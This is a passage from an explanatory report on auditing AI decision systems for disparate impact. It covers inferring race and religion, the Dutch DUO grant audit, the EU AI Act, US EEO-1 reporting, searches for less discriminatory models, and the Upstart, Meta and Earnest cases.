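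The ranges were also wide when Kallus and colleagues used location and income to infer race in about 15,000 mortgage applications. They included the true gaps but also a gap of zero. The method gave a clearer answer for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, because the patients' records included genetic variants closely related to race. Among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one for Asian patients than for others. Bounds can therefore establish a disparity when the proxies are strong. Reporting bounds is still useful with weak proxies because it keeps an auditor from giving a precise figure that the data can't support.

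### Religion and mixed identities

Religion is harder to infer because the US census doesn't ask about it, and few other countries publish tables of surnames by religion or ethnicity. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the tables with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. The method groups similar names, including names that aren't on any list, then compares where people with those names live to where each group lives. It gave accurate probabilities for religious sects in Lebanon, where the voter registry records each voter's sect.

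The location data are important because a list alone can misclassify people. "Lee" was on the list of Asian surnames, but most voters called Lee in Florida are white or Black. Where no location data exist, Chasalow and colleagues suggest merging groups whose names overlap heavily, such as English and Irish. No list can show what someone believes, because people who leave Islam or convert to it usually keep their surnames.

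Mixed identities don't fit the method well either. A 50% probability for each of two races means the analyst is unsure which applies, not that the person belongs to both. A child with parents of different races often inherits only one parent's surname, so the method learns nothing from the other's. Some American forms offer "two or more races" as a category, but the people in it have few distinctive surnames or neighbourhoods.

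### Surveys and third parties

Asking people avoids these errors if enough of them answer. LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey, but *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has the race of only about 6% of its American members. If 6% of the 1,000 applicants in each group answered the employer's survey, the employer could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, and the results showed the right direction of bias but not its size.

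LinkedIn now combines the survey with BISG. One team holds the survey answers and inferred probabilities, while another holds the results of the AI system under test. The teams exchange encrypted data, which their software can add up without decrypting. Only the totals for each group become readable, and the software then deletes the data about individuals. It also changes some survey answers at random beforehand, so that nobody can be sure what a particular member said.

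Encryption protects privacy but doesn't make the inferred probabilities more informative. LinkedIn's measures are weighted averages, so they could understate a gap in the way shown above. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so outsiders have to trust the company to follow its own rules. Airbnb and Meta instead give part of the work to outside organisations. A third party can keep sensitive data away from the people who make decisions, but it still needs a source for that data.

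### The Dutch student grant check

A national statistics office often already has the data. The best-known case concerns DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents could get a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a simple scoring rule to choose whose address to check. The rule gave higher scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived near their parents. It did not use ethnicity, and DUO had no record of students' ethnicity. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe their audit of the rule in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*.

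After people raised concerns about bias, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands for figures on students' origins. The statistics office worked in a secure environment and released only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, with no results for groups smaller than ten. The totals covered students with each combination of the three facts used in the rule, such as university students aged 19 or 20 who lived 20 to 50 kilometres from their parents. This was enough to show the rule's effect, because students with the same combination got the same score.

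Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on origins. Their software sorted about 215,000 students from 2014 into clusters with very different chances of a high-risk score, and they then compared the clusters with the official statistics:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European migration background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
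| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, nearer their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If background made no difference within a cluster, these figures would mean that DUO rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of other students. This estimate is rough because each cluster contains many combinations.

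The clusters mostly reproduce the rule, which was designed to give high scores to vocational students who lived near their parents. Only the official statistics showed that this cluster contained so many students with a migration background. Clustering software can identify groups to investigate, but someone still needs to find out who is in them. The audit also could not compare error rates, because DUO had checked the facts for only 3,179 students.

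In 2024, after the rule had scored more than 350,000 students, the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. In June 2026, a state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to stop this kind of data-driven profiling, according to Advalvas' *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026).

Linkage gives better data than a survey with few replies, and it doesn't require the organisation to hold data on anyone's ethnicity. But it depends on a government that records origins and is willing to help. Dutch statistics classify people's background by where they and their parents were born, so they would miss a Black student whose grandparents had moved to the Netherlands.

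### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

The EU has made it easier for organisations to use sensitive data to look for bias. Under Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system could process data such as ethnicity or religion if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer had to meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
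- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why it needed the data.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, Article 4a has provided a broader legal basis since 27 July 2026. In its proposal for the article, the European Commission kept these safeguards but extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems. It also extended it to developers and users of other AI systems where the processing is necessary and proportionate. An employer that buys a hiring tool could then test it on its own applicants instead of relying on the developer.

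The permission doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about their religion, so an organisation without the data still has to obtain them lawfully. The condition that no other party receives the data could also make it hard to use an outside facilitator. A system that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under the act, so Article 4a would probably not have covered DUO's scoring rule.

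### The end of American workforce reports

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Since 1966, large employers had sent the EEOC an annual report, the EEO-1, on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers in each broad job category. The requirement covered companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50, as Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. In July 2026 the commission proposed ending these reports, along with similar ones from unions, schools, universities and state and local governments. On 8 December it voted 2–1 to end the EEO-1 requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

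The EEOC argued in its proposal that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate against people who don't belong to minorities, and that collecting the data without any allegation of discrimination may violate the Constitution. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, says the commission can still subpoena the data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic commissioner, voted against the change and said it would make discrimination harder to prove.

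The reports could not have shown the disparate impact of a hiring tool, because they counted workers, not applicants. They mainly helped investigators decide which employers to examine. A subpoena can't fully replace them, because the commission needs a reason to open an investigation before it can demand the data, and rejected applicants rarely know enough to provide one.

### Should organisations collect the data?

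Without the data, a disparity can last for years, as it did at DUO, and this is the main argument for collecting them. The main argument against is that the data can harm the people they are meant to protect. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone could identify individuals from group results, or reuse the data to discriminate. These risks grow as an organisation collects more data and keeps them longer. Lucas adds that some companies used workforce data to set diversity targets and rewarded managers for meeting them, which she considers unlawful.

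These dangers are good reasons to control who sees the data and for how long, but they don't show that collecting it is wrong. An employer can ask applicants on a voluntary form, store the answers where recruiters can't see them, and release only group totals to whoever audits the screening. Refusing to collect the data also doesn't prevent others from guessing people's race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* notes that anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can calculate a BISG estimate. The estimate is less accurate than the person's own answer, and it can be made even for people who would have declined to answer.

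## What can an organisation do when it finds a disparity?

An impact ratio shows that a gap exists but not what to change. The organisation has to find the part of the process that produces the gap and decide whether that part is worth keeping.

### Finding the source of the gap

The cause may be a feature, the label, the threshold or a stage outside the model. An organisation can look for it by changing one thing at a time and measuring the disparity again. If the employer in the hiring example retrains its screen without one feature and the impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.82, that feature accounts for about a quarter of the gap. If independent reviewers find that managers underrated many suitable people in group B, the label needs correcting.

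A gap can also arise because a model predicts less well for one group. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) argues that American lenders and regulators have concentrated on equal approval and interest rates, and have neglected this problem. Better data may help such a group more than a lower threshold would.

The fullest public record of such a diagnosis concerns Upstart, an American company whose AI model assesses personal loan applicants for banks. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that Upstart's use of educational data could harm Black borrowers. The groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. The firm's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less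 than 90% of the rate for white applicants.

The banks' own lending rules might have caused this gap. To rule that out, Relman Colfax counted only people who would have qualified with at least one bank if Upstart's model had approved them. It also compared results with and without the adjustments Upstart makes to its model's output. The gap remained, which suggested that the model was the cause.

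The organisation should next ask what purpose the part causing the disparity serves. It can remove a feature that adds nothing to accuracy, and a requirement like Duke Power's diploma may be unrelated to the job. Lenders have an obvious reason to predict defaults and early repayments, as Upstart's model does. When the purpose is valid, the organisation can look for a less discriminatory alternative, which serves the same purpose about as well with less disparate impact.

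### Many models with similar accuracy

The original hiring screen makes 400 mistakes about 2,000 applicants. Another model could make 400 mistakes about different people, and so select a different share of each group. Researchers call this model multiplicity. A developer can take advantage of it by training a family of models with different features, settings or random starting points, and comparing them on applicants that none of the models has seen. Suppose the employer gets these results:

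| Model | Selected from A (suited) | Selected from B (suited) | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 500 (400) | 380 (240) | 80.0% | 0.76 |
| Same features, new random start | 502 (398) | 376 (238) | 79.7% | 0.75 |
| Without career gaps | 482 (390) | 396 (248) | 79.9% | 0.82 |
| Without career gaps, new settings | 464 (380) | 410 (252) | 79.5% | 0.88 |
| Trained for equal selection rates | 440 (350) | 440 (255) | 76.5% | 1.00 |

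Ignoring career gaps results in two fewer correct decisions out of 2,000 than the original screen and raises the ratio of selection rates above 0.8. Changing the settings as well results in ten fewer and raises the ratio to 0.88. Equalising selection rates would result in 70 fewer, which makes it much harder to describe that option as serving the same purpose equally well.

The model with the best ratio in one test may have done well partly by luck, so the developer should confirm the result on further data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) did this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They drew 100 models at a time from a pool of 10,000, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of people, and measured it on another. On the Adult income data, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1.0 or less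 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Usefulness rose slightly for random forests and fell slightly for logistic regression. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no reliable improvement.

### Should firms have to search?

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that firms should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model in hiring, lending or housing. Developers already train many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so comparing their impact ratios as well adds little work. A rejected applicant has neither the data nor the software to make this comparison. Black and colleagues also doubt that a firm can call a model "necessary" if an equally accurate one with less disparate impact was easy to find.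 They therefore want the search to be part of the employer's defence, at the second step of the American test, instead of being left entirely to the worker at the third.

This has some precedent. In the early 1970s several federal appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines* made a reasonable search for alternatives part of validation. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion instead puts the whole burden on the worker.

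How long a firm should reasonably search for a less discriminatory alternative would depend on the size of the disparity, the firm's resources and what its competitors do. Some changes are easy to make. Black and colleagues cite research on models that choose American tax returns for audit. Disparities fell when the models predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated, and the change required no new data. But an alternative may offer only a small improvement, particularly when the original model is already very accurate.

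Laufer and colleagues worked out when accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. To equalise selection rates, a perfect hiring screen would have to accept 200 unsuited people from B or reject 200 suited people from A. Their theorem measures a screen's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight on false positives. A screen with no gap and at least the same utility exists as long as the original's utility is no higher than

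*U*\* = 1 − min[*n*<sub>A</sub>/*n*<sub>+</sub>, λ*n*<sub>B</sub>/*n*<sub>−</sub>] × (*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>).

Here *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the sizes of the groups, *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of suited and unsuited applicants, and *b*<sub>A</sub> and *b*<sub>B</sub> are the base rates. With 800 suited applicants, 1,200 unsuited ones and λ = 1, the limit is 1 − 0.83 × 0.2, or 0.83. The employer's screen scores only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the employer can't argue that the gap is mathematically unavoidable. However, the theorem doesn't show how to build a better screen, because it assumes that everyone's true outcome is known.

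A firm might also object that searching for a less discriminatory model is too hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding out whether any better alternative exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But they also proved that a firm with full information can efficiently get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory model. The objection therefore fails if the law requires only a search for alternatives that are better by a meaningful amount.

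Laufer and colleagues also identify a problem with evidence in court. A claimant's expert could write a rule that selects every suited person in the employer's old records and everybody who has applied since. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but it would be useless for choosing future staff. A complex model that has memorised its data can have the same fault, which is then harder to spot. The paper concludes that a court must judge whether an alternative would reasonably be expected to work on new applicants. It also warns against treating every rejected model as proof of bad faith. In its tests on the Adult dataset, the random forest that looked best had the smallest gap on new data only 30% to 37% of the time, so even an employer searching in good faith will often pass over a model that would have had a smaller gap.

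### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

The dispute between Upstart and its monitor shows what happens when the alternative is slightly less accurate. Relman Colfax retrained Upstart's model with many combinations of its existing features and different settings. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, on which lower is better, and found that the original model's average score had a standard error of 10 points. It proposed treating any alternative within 10 points of the original as good enough, since Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it adopted the original. Two of the alternatives illustrate the choice:

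| Change from the original model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the original model before the analysis was complete. The profit figures assume, unrealistically, that the original model's predictions were exactly right. A test on later loans suggested that small differences might not last. One alternative was 8.9 points worse than a comparable baseline on loans from the period used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the testers had used data from after 2019 to choose the alternative's features, which may have made it look better than it was.

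Upstart refused to adopt the 10-point range. According to the monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart said that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy and that the right test compares the two models directly. The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. It warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, because developers have tuned the original to score well on that measure.

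The hiring example shows how the two tests can give different results. Suppose the employer tries the model with an impact ratio of 0.88 on 6,000 people, and it is right 79.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the original. That gap is smaller than the standard error of the original's accuracy, which is about 0.52 points, so the alternative passes a test like the monitor's. But suppose the models give different answers for only 198 people, and the original is correct for 114 of them. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 25, so the alternative fails a direct comparison.

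The monitor's rule requires a lender with less data to tolerate a bigger loss of accuracy, because its range is wider, while Upstart's allows a lender with enough data to reject an alternative over a trivial difference. It is better to decide before the search how large a loss would matter to the business. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders do this, for example by accepting a decline of up to 5% in a standard accuracy measure because a decline of that size wouldn't lead them to rebuild a model.

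Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever any group's impact ratio is below 0.90. It reserves its newest search method mainly for ratios below 0.80, citing the cost. According to a joint statement on Upstart's website, the company also offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the gap in approvals, but the monitor did not check that claim. Federal pressure on Upstart has since weakened because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau no longer recognises disparate impact in this kind of lending.

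### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

If no model in the family is good enough, the developer can try to reduce the gap directly. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) sorts methods for doing this by when they intervene.

Changes to the data come before training. The method called reweighing gives each training case the weight

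P(*G* = *g*) × P(*Y* = *y*) / P(*G* = *g*, *Y* = *y*).

In the hiring example, suited people from B make up 15% of the cases. If group and suitability were unrelated, they would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so each suited person from B gets a weight of 20/15, or 1.33. Each suited person from A gets 0.8. After weighting, 40% of each group appears suited, and the model is less likely to favour A. Reweighting works with any type of model, but it can discard useful information, and Amsterdam's experience shows that it may widen other gaps.

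Changes to training alter what the model tries to achieve. Instead of minimising its errors alone, it minimises

errors + λ × gap between groups,

where a larger λ buys a smaller gap with more errors. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, which Upstart now uses, a second model analyses the disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. Developers can control the trade-off closely with these methods, but training takes more computing, and a method built for one type of model may not suit another.

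An organisation can adjust a model's output without changing the model itself. The best-known method sets a separate threshold for each group, as in the method for reaching equalised odds. Zhao and Ng propose averaging the existing model's prediction with that of a simpler model trained to reduce the gap. Their approach needs the protected attribute during development but not when the system is used on a new person. An employer can also move a single threshold for everybody, since the impact ratio depends on where the threshold is set.

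### Using race or sex to correct a gap

Correcting a disparity may itself be direct discrimination. In American hiring, Title VII prohibits separate thresholds by race or sex. In Britain, an employer may use membership of an underrepresented group to choose between equally qualified candidates, but it may not give the whole group a lower threshold.

Many developers have tried to avoid direct discrimination by using the protected attribute only in training. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) criticise this approach in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* In their invented set of applicants, employers hire for work experience, women have less of it on average, and hair length is irrelevant to the job. A model trained to narrow the hiring gap, but not given applicants' sex when making decisions, learned to favour long hair. It rejected some short-haired women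 whom the ordinary model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom it would have rejected. Lipton and colleagues also proved that setting a separate threshold for each group achieves the same reduction in the gap with the least loss of accuracy. This method looks the most like direct discrimination, but it can be less arbitrary for the people it affects.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the main American precedent on correcting a disparity. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. Of the 19 people eligible for immediate promotion, 17 were white and two were Hispanic. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic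 firefighter then sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The pass rates alone were not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative. It had neither. The Court rejected a suggestion to give the oral part more weight than the written part, because changing the weights after seeing the results could break the ban on adjusting scores by race.

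But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Timing therefore matters for AI. An employer that runs its screen, sees a ratio of 0.76 and cancels the results is close to New Haven's position. It would have a much better argument if it had compared five models before anyone applied, because no applicant would have lost a result.

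Black and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison is lawful because, although the developer looks at race when choosing a model, no applicant's result depends on her own race. They also point out that the 2023 ruling against affirmative action in college admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, concerned race as a factor in individual decisions. They accept, however, that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

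The Office of Legal Counsel rejects even the more cautious approach. It holds that a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because some people lose places as a result. On this view, an employer that chose the model with a ratio of 0.88 to alter the racial balance would discriminate against group A, from which it would select 36 fewer people. The office cites, among other opinions, a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal in 2024 to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy, which the lower court had upheld.

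The office's view is hard to reconcile with Title VII, which can make an employer liable for refusing an alternative with less disparate impact. To comply, an employer has to compare the alternatives' effects and act on the comparison. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question for algorithms, though, so a cautious American employer should compare models before using them, record a job-related reason for each change, and avoid setting a racial target.

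Some corrections in use are harder to classify. Upstart groups colleges by their graduates' average income. According to Relman Colfax, Upstart adjusts the income figure for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, so that on average these colleges count the same as others. The adjustment depends on the college's racial make-up, not the applicant's race, but it is plainly meant to reduce a racial disparity.

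### Meta's housing advertisements

In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department case over housing advertisements. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms showed the ads to an audience that differed by sex and estimated race from the people eligible to see them. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

As an advertisement runs, Meta's system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of the eligible audience, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but 62% of those who see the advertisement, the variance is 12%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of the covered advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race.

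An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied and tested the method on artificial data. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that Guidehouse had confirmed Meta was meeting the targets. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* lists five of Guidehouse's reports up to late 2024. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, and Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job advertisements.

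The targets count views, not people, and Meta can meet them by showing an advertisement to fewer men instead of more women. Researchers who bought real advertisements to test the system found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. In the 2022 settlement, the Justice Department required Meta to steer its results towards a racial balance, but in 2026 the department's lawyers described neutral changes with that purpose as discrimination.

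### Earnest's student loans

Earnest, a student lender, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that it had not tested its AI underwriting model for disparate impact. The model scored applicants partly on their college's cohort default rate, the share of its former students who had defaulted on their loans. According to the state, this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it counted other people's defaults against them. Until 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

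Massachusetts requires Earnest to maintain written policies and a team to oversee its models, test the models for unfair lending, and report to the attorney general. It set no numerical target like Meta's. This approach directs attention to the features and rules that cause a gap, and it avoids the legal risk of steering towards a racial balance. But the public can't tell from the terms how large a gap Earnest may leave. The state relied partly on its own consumer protection law, which the federal lending rule of July 2026 did not change.
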